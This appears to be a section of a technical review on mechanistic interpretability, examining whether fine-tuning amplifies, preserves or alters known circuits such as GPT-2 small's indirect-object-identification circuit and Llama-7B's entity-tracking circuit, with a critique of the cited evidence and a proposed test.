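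## Strengthening of a circuit by training on its own task

The simplest fine-tuning experiment trains the model on the task that its circuit already performs. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts before any fine-tuning, so it has little left to learn about choosing between them. Further training could still change which heads perform the task or how they do it. Chhabra and colleagues found that it made the existing circuit much stronger and added some heads that do the same jobs as the old ones, which they call circuit amplification.

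### The experiment

Chhabra and colleagues generated 6,360 sentences from the 15 original IOI templates, each ending in the right name, and trained GPT-2 small to predict every next token in them. The learning rate was 10^-5, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, was 0.1. With 10 sentences per update, one epoch took 636 updates and 100 epochs took 63,600. They chose this dataset size because the model might overfit with too few sentences and, they reasoned, changes in the model would be hard to detect with too many.

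They traced the circuit again by hand after seven lengths of training, following the same steps as Wang and colleagues.

In the table, the "full model" and "circuit" columns give average logit differences. The "added heads" column gives the newly traced circuit's logit difference minus that of the 26 original heads, with both run in the fine-tuned model. The last column is this value divided by the circuit's logit difference. The zero-epoch row comes from Wang and colleagues.

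| Epochs | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit size | Added heads | Share of added heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 98.4% | 1.92% | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 99.5% | 1.95% | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 98.4% | 1.98% | 1.48 | 10% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 99.7% | 2.08% | 0.91 | 5% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 99.9% | 2.25% | 0.37 | 2% |
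| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 99.5% | 2.41% | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 99.3% | 2.68% | 0.41 | 1.5% |

(For 50 epochs the paper prints a faithfulness of 99.7%, but its own logit differences give 99.5%.)

A logit difference of 6.32 corresponds to odds of about 560 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The odds rise to about 105,000 to 1 after 3 epochs and about 450 billion to 1 after 100 epochs.

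Chhabra and colleagues do not define their percentages for circuit size. The percentages cannot be shares of the model's heads, since 1.92% of 144 heads is fewer than three. They may be shares of all pairs of a head and a token position, the measure Wang and colleagues used when they put the original circuit at 1.1%. Whatever the unit, the circuit grew by about 40% between the first epoch and the hundredth.

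The gap between circuit and full model never exceeded 0.25, compared with 0.46 before fine-tuning. This shows that the tracing found the heads that matter at each stage, but not whether those heads already mattered before fine-tuning. The MLPs seem to have changed little. When Chhabra and colleagues patched them one at a time in the 3-epoch model, only the first-layer MLP mattered much, as in the original model. But ablating all the later MLPs together did great damage to the original model, so they could still matter jointly in the fine-tuned one.

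### Where the growth lies

Part of the amplification comes from original heads performing the same functions more strongly. The main example is the name mover L9H9, which after 3 epochs attended much less to the subject and wrote more strongly in favour of the indirect object. The other name movers changed in the same way. Ablating all the original heads of one role also changed the logit difference much more than before fine-tuning. New heads joined the circuit, each in a role that an original head already had. Some backup name movers, including L10H10, became ordinary name movers. L10H10's direct effect on the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

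Chhabra and colleagues count the growing number of heads among the main contributors to the circuit's strengthening, but their figures support this only for the early epochs. Nearly all of the long-run growth comes from heads that were in the circuit from the start. Before fine-tuning, these 26 heads produce a logit difference of 3.10. On their own, they reach about 9.3 after 3 epochs and 26.2 after 100. The added heads contribute 2.2 of the circuit's total of 11.50 after 3 epochs, but only 0.41 of 26.65 after 100, even though the circuit has more parts by then. Their share of the gain over the original 3.10 falls from 38% after 1 epoch to 26% after 3 and under 2% after 100.

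The figures for the later epochs are less exact than they look. Chhabra and colleagues treat the contribution of the added heads as helpful, but they report it as an absolute value, which would be the same for a harmful contribution of equal size. They report no spread across repeated training runs. They also first gave the circuit's logit difference after 25 epochs as 19.75, then corrected it to 19.45 in a later version of the paper. That correction of 0.30 is almost as large as the 0.37 that the added heads contribute at the same stage.

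The added heads may have more than a negligible effect in the intact model, even though their share is only 1.5%. The share measures what the circuit loses without them, and other heads can make up for part of that loss. For instance, a negative name mover may suppress the right name less when fewer heads are promoting it.

The original heads can grow even if some of them change function. The original 26 include eight backup name movers, so when one of these becomes a name mover, the gain counts as growth of the original heads. For L10H10, this change was smaller than the labels suggest, since *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) classes it as already similar to a name mover in the original GPT-2 small.

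Cross-model patching provides more direct evidence about individual heads. Chhabra and colleagues patched attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one, one head at a time, and report that every head in the original circuit performed its function better with the new pattern. Fine-tuning had therefore changed where these heads attend, in addition to any change in how strongly they write. The test does not show how much of the rise from 3.56 to 11.56 comes from attention, because each patch changes only one head and leaves the others as they were in the original model.

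### Why negative name movers grow stronger

Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. One of them, L11H10, did so more strongly after 3 epochs of training than before, and these heads did not shrink or disappear in longer training. This is surprising because training on correct answers should weaken them, especially if they exist to hedge the model's prediction, as Wang and colleagues speculated. The indirect object is always correct in IOI sentences, so hedging only adds to the loss. Chhabra and colleagues connect the result to earlier work suggesting that such heads suppress copying in general and play a central part in self-repair, but they do not explain why training should strengthen them.

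Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a mechanism that could account for it. Instead of deleting an upstream signal, they varied its strength in steps and measured what each downstream part contributed to the answer at every step. For many parts the result was a straight line:

contribution = constant + γ · λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is a complete reversal. If γ is negative, the part opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven fit this linear relation, and all seven were counterweights.

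A counterweight can become stronger without any change to its own weights. If the name movers write three times as much as before, the counterweight's opposing output also grows about threefold. This explanation fits L10H7, which is a strong counterweight, but it fits L11H10 less well, because that head did not reliably follow the linear relationship. L11H10 is also the negative name mover for which Chhabra and colleagues show the growth. Ahmad and colleagues claim the linear relationship only for signals within the range that occurs naturally in the unmodified model, and a name mover that has become several times stronger is outside that range.

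Training also creates little pressure to remove these heads, because once the right name has nearly all of the probability, raising its logit further hardly lowers the loss.

### The greater-than task

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a year later than the first. They fine-tuned the model for 3 epochs and this time found the circuit automatically, with EAP-IG. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones, so it cannot exceed 100%. After fine-tuning, the full model scored 95% and the circuit alone 84%, about the same as the full model before fine-tuning.

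The circuit kept 88% of the full model's score. The IOI circuits kept more, but the comparison means little because the two tasks use different scores and Chhabra and colleagues traced the circuits by different methods.

MLPs matter much more in this task than in IOI. In the original circuit, heads such as L9H1 attend to the starting year and pass it to the layer 9 MLP, which raises the logits of later years. Chhabra and colleagues measured each component's direct effect on the logits by applying the unembedding to its output. After fine-tuning, L9H1 still mainly raised the logit of the starting year, but the average size of this effect grew from 17.31 to 36.72. The MLP still gave later years higher logits than earlier ones, and the largest differences between them grew from about 40 to about 140.

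The outputs kept the same shape, but their values grew by factors of about 2 and 3.5. Amplification therefore also occurs outside IOI and in MLPs, although the detailed evidence comes from one head and one MLP. The score could not have shown growth this large because the original model was already within 16 points of the maximum.

### How training widens the margin

The logit difference can also grow without any improvement in how the model finds the right name. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability. For one prediction it equals

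loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−gap))

where the sum has one term for each wrong token, and the gap is the right token's logit minus that of the wrong one. Suppose the right token already has the highest logit, so that every gap is positive. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 then widens every gap and lowers the loss, but it changes no prediction. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves this for any classifier with perfect accuracy on its training data. For linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on examples that they can separate perfectly, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the weights grow without limit while the loss approaches zero.

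This effect can dominate training. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, the updates aligned strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits.

The IOI results are consistent with this. After the first epoch, the wrong name has a probability below 0.2% on a prompt with the average logit difference, yet the logit difference later grows more than fourfold. It rises by 3.4 between 25 and 50 epochs and by 4.0 between 50 and 100, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

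Weight decay can limit how large the margin grows. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. Its margin levelled off near 18.4, where the decay balanced the optimiser's steps, whereas margins kept rising without weight decay. In their main comparison, each update shrank the weights by 0.1% before the gradient step. At the learning rate and weight decay that Chhabra and colleagues used, each update shrinks the weights by only 0.0001%, which adds up to at most about 6% over 63,600 updates. Their decay was therefore too weak to stop the growth within 100 epochs.

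(The 18.4 is not directly comparable to a logit difference. Barron and colleagues compare the right token with all the others combined, so their margin is always smaller. If all 50,256 wrong tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary had the same logit, the logit difference would exceed the margin by ln 50,256 ≈ 10.8.)

### Could it be a general rescaling?

Much of the evidence that fine-tuning amplifies the circuit could also be produced by a uniform increase in the logits. After 3 epochs of fine-tuning, GPT-2 small's logit difference rose from 3.56 to 11.56, a factor of 3.2. If training had only multiplied all the logits by 3.2, every head's direct effect would be 3.2 times as large. This includes the harmful effect of the negative name movers, which would then need no separate explanation. Ablating a group of heads would also change the logit difference 3.2 times as much. The circuit might even seem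 to gain heads, because some that were previously below a fixed threshold would now exceed it. To distinguish a stronger circuit from rescaled logits, researchers would have to divide each ablation effect by the model's total logit difference, but Chhabra and colleagues report absolute changes.

GPT-2 small has parts that could produce such a rescaling. The normalisation step before the unembedding divides the final vector by its size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that write in directions with almost no effect on the logits. They make the vector larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and the model becomes less confident but rarely changes which token it ranks first. If fine-tuning weakened these neurons, the logits would move further apart. Their known effects are modest, though, and far from tripling a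 logit difference. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the three strongest reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by a little over 3%.

Several results also suggest that training for 3 epochs did more than rescale the logits. Rescaling would not change the attention patterns, so moving the 3-epoch model's patterns into the original model would have had no effect, but it did. The heads' direct effects also grew by different factors. Rescaling by 3.2 would have raised L10H10's direct effect from 0.4 to about 1.3, but it rose to 1.8.

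The training objective penalises a uniform rescaling, because the model had to predict every token, including the names, places and objects that the generator chose at random. More extreme logits would increase the loss wherever the next token is unpredictable, so the rescaling would have to be limited to predictable positions, such as the last name in each sentence. This penalty weakens over many epochs, because a model that memorises the 6,360 sentences can predict the random words too.

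Measuring accuracy over the whole vocabulary would be a further test. Before fine-tuning, the right name is the model's top choice on about 80% of prompts. Multiplying the logits cannot change that figure, because it keeps the tokens in the same order. Chhabra and colleagues describe a significant boost in accuracy, but the results they cite are the logit differences in the table.

The evidence supports a real change in the heads during the first 3 epochs, but it is weaker for the rise from 11.56 to 26.83. Chhabra and colleagues state that their findings hold at the other stages, but they show attention patterns and direct effects only for the 3-epoch model. One would also expect the long, steady growth after epoch 3 if training were only widening the margin.

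### Prompts outside the templates

Even if the heads themselves changed, fine-tuning may have produced a rule that works only for the 15 templates instead of strengthening the old mechanism. Chhabra and colleagues computed the logit differences on sentences from the fine-tuning dataset, where such a rule would score as well as a general one. Testing on new sentences from the same generator would not distinguish the two, because those sentences would follow the same templates. They would rarely repeat a training sentence exactly, since the generator combines 15 templates with 9,900 ordered pairs of names.

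One such rule is to pick whichever name differs from the most recent one. This works because the last name before the gap is the wrong answer in every IOI sentence. Perfect accuracy would therefore not show whether a model follows this rule or detects the repeated name. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

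*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a circuit's faithfulness score can depend on the prompt templates, even without fine-tuning. Nainani and colleagues tested the original GPT-2 small and its IOI circuit on two altered prompt formats. DoubleIO repeats the indirect object once, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Rebecca was happy. Mark gave flowers to". TripleIO adds another sentence about Rebecca, so that her name occurs three times and Mark's twice. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

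| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit traced on these prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The full model got worse with each repetition, consistent with the results of the similar test by Wang and colleagues. The isolated circuit did nearly as well as before and outperformed the full model.

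Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input only at the second "Mark", because no other position mattered on ordinary IOI prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Rebecca" occurs more than once. The isolated circuit avoids the wrong name because it detects only the repetition of "Mark", but the full model does not work this way. The S-inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "Mark" in the isolated circuit.

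Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits on the altered prompts by path patching. All 26 original heads reappeared, and they found no need for others. The only changes were extra connections from the repetitions of "Rebecca" to the early heads, which raised the number of edges from 110 to 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO. How the full model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. It does better when "Rebecca" comes first, and the previous token head L2H2 favours whichever name comes first.

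Faithfulness was 0.90 on the original templates but rose to 1.29 and 2.59 when the prompts contained an extra sentence or two. The scores above 98% for the fine-tuned circuits could be just as specific to their templates. The heads in these circuits are enough for the sentences used in training, but they might behave differently if both names occurred twice.

Running the fine-tuned model on the altered prompts would also test for amplification, but Chhabra and colleagues did not do this. In the original model, the logit difference is 61% of its usual value on DoubleIO and 35% on TripleIO. If fine-tuning had strengthened the whole mechanism by a common factor, the 3-epoch model should keep these proportions and score roughly 7.0 and 4.1. If the model had learned to avoid the most recent name, the extra sentences should hardly matter, and both scores should stay near 11.56. Scores far below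 7.0 and 4.1 would mean that much of the improvement depends on the exact form of the training sentences.

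## Survival of a circuit under training on other data

People rarely fine-tune a model on the exact behaviour whose circuit someone has traced. They train it on conversations, mathematics or code, which may strengthen the circuit, damage it or leave it unchanged. In the first detailed study of this, Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit for entity tracking in Llama-7B, a model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small, then looked for it in three versions that developers had fine-tuned for other purposes.

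Vicuna-7B learned from conversations that users had shared online, and Goat-7B from synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic problems but updated all the weights.

### The entity-tracking circuit

The prompts have the form "The apple is in box F, … Box F contains the", with seven boxes in the list. Each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model cannot simply continue a phrase it has already read. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

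Prakash and colleagues found the circuit by path patching and sorted its heads into four groups, lettered in the order of discovery, from the output backwards. In the order in which they act, they are:

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | its own clause | unknown, to the values of C |
| C, position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | the object's position, to the values of B |
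| B, position transmitters | 7 | the last word | "F" in the question | the object's position, to the queries of A |
| A, value fetchers | 40 | the last word | "apple" | the object, to the output |

The value fetchers copy the object directly from the word "apple", and the other groups only help them find it. The position transmitters thus do a similar job to the S-inhibition heads in IOI.

Prakash and colleagues tested what each group of heads passes on by replacing the group's outputs with those from a prompt that lists different objects. Suppose that in the original prompt the document, the pot and the cross are in boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about Box X. In the other prompt, the answer is "computer", the third object listed. After the replacement, the model should answer "computer" if the group carries the object, or "cross", the third object in the original prompt, if it carries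 the position.

An automated search identified the heads in each group that produced these effects. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried the position. The structure readers showed no effect in any of the tests, so their name is based only on where they attend.

Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model tracks position by numbering the pairs of objects and boxes. It does not seem to count words. Irrelevant text before or after the list made little difference to the patching, with success rates of about 0.35, but an extra object and box at the start lowered the rate to 0.25.

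### Llama's circuit in its fine-tuned versions

Besides Goat-7B, Prakash and colleagues ran the 72 heads from Llama-7B in the other two fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama-7B circuit | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
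| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

The random baseline circuits scored far below 0.14, the accuracy expected from guessing among the seven objects. Ablating this many heads evidently makes the model rarely output any of them, so an accuracy above 0.65 is strong evidence that the old heads still perform the task.

Vicuna is the clearest case of survival. Training on conversations neither helped nor hurt entity tracking, and the original heads still account for nearly all of the model's performance on it. Training on arithmetic, though it looks unrelated, improved entity tracking considerably. About two fifths of the improvement appears in the original heads alone, which score higher in Goat and FLoat than the full Llama-7B model did.

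The rest of the improvement requires other heads, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. Part of their evidence is that the circuits they traced in Goat and FLoat have 175 heads each, compared with 72 in Llama-7B. This comparison is weak because they set the starting number of heads by hand, at 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for each of the other two. Pruning then removed only 18 heads from the Llama-7B circuit and 25 from each of the others. For the structure readers, they started with 5 heads in Llama-7B and 40 in Goat, and pruning removed only one, from Goat.

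A better test is to run the larger circuits in the original model. Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in Llama-7B, above the full model's 0.66. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads outside this circuit work against the right answer, so ablating them helps. Replacing Llama's circuit with Goat's raises accuracy by 0.11 in Llama-7B and by 0.08 in Goat, which suggests that the additional heads were already useful before the arithmetic training. FLoat's circuit suggests the opposite, since it adds only 0.03 in Llama-7B but 0.10 in FLoat. It remains unclear whether training recruited new heads or improved access to old ones.

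The larger circuits are only roughly supersets of the original. Counting a head only if it recurs in the same group, 54 of the 72 original heads (75%) appear in Goat's circuit, and 54 appear in FLoat's. The Jaccard index is lower, at 0.28, because it also counts the heads found only in the larger circuits. The overlap is still far above chance. Llama's and Goat's value fetchers share 27 heads, whereas two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 1,024 heads, would share about 3. Of the 13 value fetchers missing from Goat's group, five reappear among its position transmitters, which are active at the same word, so the overlap by group slightly understates how much of the circuit survived.

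The groups kept their functions. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the object and position tests in the fine-tuned versions, the value fetchers still carried the object, more effectively than before, and the position transmitters and detectors still carried the position.

Cross-model patching, which copies head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B, was used to locate the improvement. The value fetchers' outputs alone brought Llama-7B up to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and the position transmitters' outputs gave a smaller but substantial gain. The second result is more informative. The value fetchers come last, so their outputs already include every improvement in the heads and MLPs before them, and patching them could recover the full gain wherever it arose. The position transmitters mostly carry positional information, so a gain from patching them indicates that the fine-tuned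 models have become better at locating the object.

### Four fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, the most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Chhabra and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in four versions of the model fine-tuned on broader data. Others had already published three of these models. Chhabra and colleagues trained the fourth for one epoch on about 213,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, mixed with all 6,360 of their IOI sentences. The "full model" and "circuit" columns again give logit differences, and the first row comes from the original IOI work.

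| Fine-tuning data | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 3.10 | 87% | 1.1% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 100% | 1.92% |
| arXiv mathematics | 4.50 | 4.36 | 96.8% | 1.95% |
| Dolly (instructions and answers) | 5.39 | 5.28 | 98% | 1.95% |
| TinyStories and IOI sentences | 13.51 | 13.19 | 97.6% | 1.92% |

None of the four versions lost the behaviour. The logit difference was lowest after training on WikiText, corresponding to odds of about 32 to 1 for the right name, compared with 35 to 1 in the original model. The odds were 90 to 1 after training on mathematics and about 220 to 1 after training on Dolly.

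Chhabra and colleagues present the table as evidence that general fine-tuning amplifies the circuit too. This is wrong for WikiText, where the logit difference fell slightly. It rose for mathematics and Dolly, but a general rescaling of the logits could also explain that. We also cannot infer from the difference between 4.50 and 5.39 which kind of data helps more, because the two models come from different developers and Chhabra and colleagues do not report the training length or learning rate for either model.

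Because its training data included IOI sentences, the TinyStories version does not test whether the circuit survives unrelated training. These sentences made up only about 3% of the samples, yet the logit difference reached 13.51, more than twice the 6.32 that the same sentences produced in one epoch on their own. Stories about a few named characters may also exercise the circuit, or spreading out the IOI sentences may have given them more influence. With shuffled batches of ten, roughly 5,600 updates would include at least one IOI sentence, compared with 636 when the model trained on nothing else, and the Adam optimiser that Chhabra and colleagues used takes steps whose size depends little on the gradient's size. A run on TinyStories alone would separate the two explanations, but they do not report one.

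A more serious gap is that Chhabra and colleagues report only scores and circuit sizes for these four versions. They do not list the heads in each circuit or say how many are among the original 26. They also do not run the original circuit inside the new models, as they did for the models trained only on IOI. The table shows that the behaviour survived. But they traced each circuit afresh, and a faithful circuit could use different heads, so we cannot tell whether the original circuit survived.

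The WikiText row also casts some doubt on the evidence for amplification. Its circuit is as large as the one after an epoch of IOI training, and more faithful, although nothing in this model grew stronger. Chhabra and colleagues did not apply their own tracing procedure to the original GPT-2 small, so the WikiText model is the closest thing to a control. If their percentages use the same unit as the 1.1% for the original circuit, much of the apparent growth from 1.1% to 1.92% may come from their tracing procedure rather than from training.

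### The same induction heads on new text

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares heads in a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, which was trained on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText, both collections of web text. Xu looked for induction heads using test sequences with a random pair of tokens "A B", some filler, and then "A" again. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if, at the second "A", it gave the "B" at least 50 times the attention that an even spread would give it.

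Five heads passed this threshold at the end of the FineWeb training: L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8 and L8H10. Only the same five passed it after the training on OpenWebText, so the Jaccard index between the two sets is 1. The strength of their preference for the "B" hardly changed between the two measurements.

This is good evidence that further training need not change the roles of heads, but the conditions were mild. Both collections are English web text, as Xu points out, and the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens. The comparison also measures only where the heads attend, not how much they matter. A head could keep attending to the right place after later parts of the model had stopped using its output. Xu ablated three of the five heads individually, and each ablation lowered accuracy on the test sequences by 5 to 10 percentage points from 16.1%, but this was done only on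 the model from before the switch.

### Moving circuits between base and instruction-tuned models

Edges are a stricter test than heads, and the best evidence on them again comes from larger models. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 estimation questions, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or, in the control version, a string of Xs. The score was the logit of the correct option minus that of the option matching the irrelevant number.

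For each model and each kind of anchor, Owusu and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. They then ran the control prompt, replacing the activations on all other edges with those from the anchored prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the retained edges recover the whole difference between the two prompts, and 0 means they recover none of it.

The circuits of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart shared 64–66% of their edges, compared with 5% expected for two random sets of this size. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66–71%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit's edges only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

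Function transferred much less evenly. In the table, "other version" means that the edges come from the instruction-tuned counterpart of a base model, or from the base counterpart of an instruction-tuned model.

| Anchor | Model tested | Its own circuit | Its own circuit for the other anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Low | Qwen instruct | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
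| Low | Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Low | Llama instruct | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| High | Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| High | Qwen instruct | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| High | Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| High | Llama instruct | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random edge sets scored about zero in every row, so instruction tuning did not replace the pathway with an unrelated one. But for low anchors, the transferred circuit scored further from 1 than the model's own circuit in all four models. A score of 1.86 is also a failure, because the retained edges overshoot the difference they should reproduce. Transfer was better for high anchors, and in the Llama base model the transferred circuit did better than the model's own.

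Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes which edges matter most. That may be right, but some of the unevenness has nothing to do with training. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, exchanging the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits changed the scores from 0.89 to 1.74 and from 1.07 to 0.46, with no change in the weights. For low anchors in the Qwen base model, the instruction-tuned model's low-anchor circuit scored 0.29, while its high-anchor circuit scored 0.78. If instruction tuning had moved the pathway, one would expect both circuits to fail. An unstable ranking of edges near the cut-off would explain the pattern at least as well, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without repeated samples of questions.

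Larger circuits transferred well. Owusu and colleagues also score each ranking by the area under its faithfulness curve as the share of retained edges rises from 0 to 100%. Borrowed circuits scored 0.90–0.99, compared with 0.92–0.97 for a model's own circuits and 0.25–0.33 for random ones. However, small circuits barely affect this score, since those with up to 5% of the edges cover only a twentieth of the range. The Qwen base model could therefore score 0.91 overall with a borrowed ranking that scored 0.29 at 5% of edges.

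Instruction tuning roughly tripled the average effect of an anchor on the score in Qwen. As with arithmetic and entity tracking, training changed the behaviour even though the data did not target it.

### When is training data unrelated?

Subject matter can be a very poor guide to whether data is unrelated to a circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task they call Colored Objects, which involves no names or indirect objects. The model reads about, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does this task poorly, so the researchers traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium.

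Of the 32 heads that were in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The two tasks use the same heads to detect a repeated word (the second "Mark", or the second "pencil") and largely the same heads to copy the answer. They differ in the step between detection and copying. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's logit. In Colored Objects, three other heads steer the copying heads towards the right colour.

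The inhibition heads are also present in Colored Objects, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the shared heads can play the same role in both tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on Colored Objects would train most of the IOI circuit, even if the two tasks seem unrelated.

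The 78% overlap is not a general figure, though. In preliminary work on other tasks, such as predicting a larger number or the capital of a country, Merullo and colleagues saw virtually no overlap with IOI. In GPT-2 Large and XL, a preliminary look at the heads that act directly on the output found no clear overlap even between IOI and Colored Objects. Nobody has measured the overlap between these two tasks in GPT-2 small. Even when two tasks share many components, training on one can harm the other, as Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*.

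Ordinary text is harder than an artificial task to classify as related or unrelated to the circuit. A Wikipedia biography often repeats names, for example, and a model may well use the name movers to predict the next word. It makes more sense to measure how much the model uses the circuit on a given dataset. One could run the original GPT-2 small on the new data, ablate the 26 IOI heads, and compare the rise in prediction loss with the rise from ablating random heads in the same layers. If the loss rises no more for the IOI heads than for the random ones, the model makes no special use of the circuit on that data.

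### A decisive test on GPT-2 small

Such a measurement would be the first step of an experiment that could settle the question. The researcher would choose several datasets on which the model uses the circuit to different degrees, perhaps greater-than sentences and computer code for low use and stories about named people for high use, and remove anything resembling an IOI sentence. Another dataset should resemble GPT-2's original web training data, to show what further training does when the data is not new. Each dataset needs several runs of equal length, long enough for the model to improve clearly on the new data, because a circuit will survive trivially if the weights have barely changed.

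The researcher would then run the original 26 heads inside every version, with random circuits matched by layer as a baseline, and express the result as a share of that version's own logit difference. Prakash and colleagues applied this test to Llama-7B, but it is missing for the four GPT-2 versions. The researcher would also need to trace the original model again by the same procedure as the others, and check where the heads attend and what they copy, since the heads can still be enough to perform the task after their roles have changed.

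Scores for the whole circuit could still miss a second route to the answer. The interchange experiments by He and colleagues offer a sharper check. Besides testing subsets of the 14 most influential heads, they tried all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and no pair could replace the three S-inhibition heads. Repeating this search after fine-tuning would show whether the decisive signal still passes through the same three heads or another small set now controls the answer. The comparison should include success rates as well as the number of heads, because that number is very sensitive to the threshold.

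If the logit difference stayed stable while the original heads' share of it fell, other heads would have taken over. If the logit difference fell but the original heads still accounted for nearly all of what remained, training would have weakened the circuit without replacing it. If survival depends on the data, the damage or strengthening should grow with how much the model uses the circuit on each dataset. These tests don't require unusual computing resources. Chhabra and colleagues used 11 GPU-hours for all their fine-tuning and 50 to run the resulting models.

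## Changes in what individual heads do

Chhabra and colleagues report that several heads in GPT-2 small changed function, both after training on correct IOI sentences and after training on sentences with deliberate errors. Their evidence is mostly where each head attends and which logits it raises, but both can change for reasons other than a new function.

### Role, strength and attention

Take a single head's direct effect on the logit of a name N. If u_N is the column of the unembedding that belongs to N, and we ignore the final normalisation, the head at position i adds

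contribution to N = Σ_j a_ij · (x_j · W_OV · u_N)

a_ij is again the attention weight on position j, and the term in brackets is how much the head adds to the logit of N per unit of attention.

In a **change of strength**, the head attends to the same kind of token and pushes the same logit in the same direction, but its direct effect grows or shrinks. To show this, researchers need to measure the head's direct effect before and after training and compare the change with that in the model's total logit difference, because a general rescaling of the logits would also change the head's effect.

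In a **change of attention alone**, the weights a_ij shift but the bracket stays the same. If L9H9 moved its attention from "Rebecca" to "Mark", it would raise the logit of "Mark" but still copy whatever it attends to. Attention maps show that attention has shifted, but not what the head writes. For example, *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) maps how every head's attention changed in a 32-layer model. Attention to rare words generally rose in layers 8–19 and fell from layer 20 onward. Some heads may have taken on new roles, or they may all work as before and only receive different inputs.

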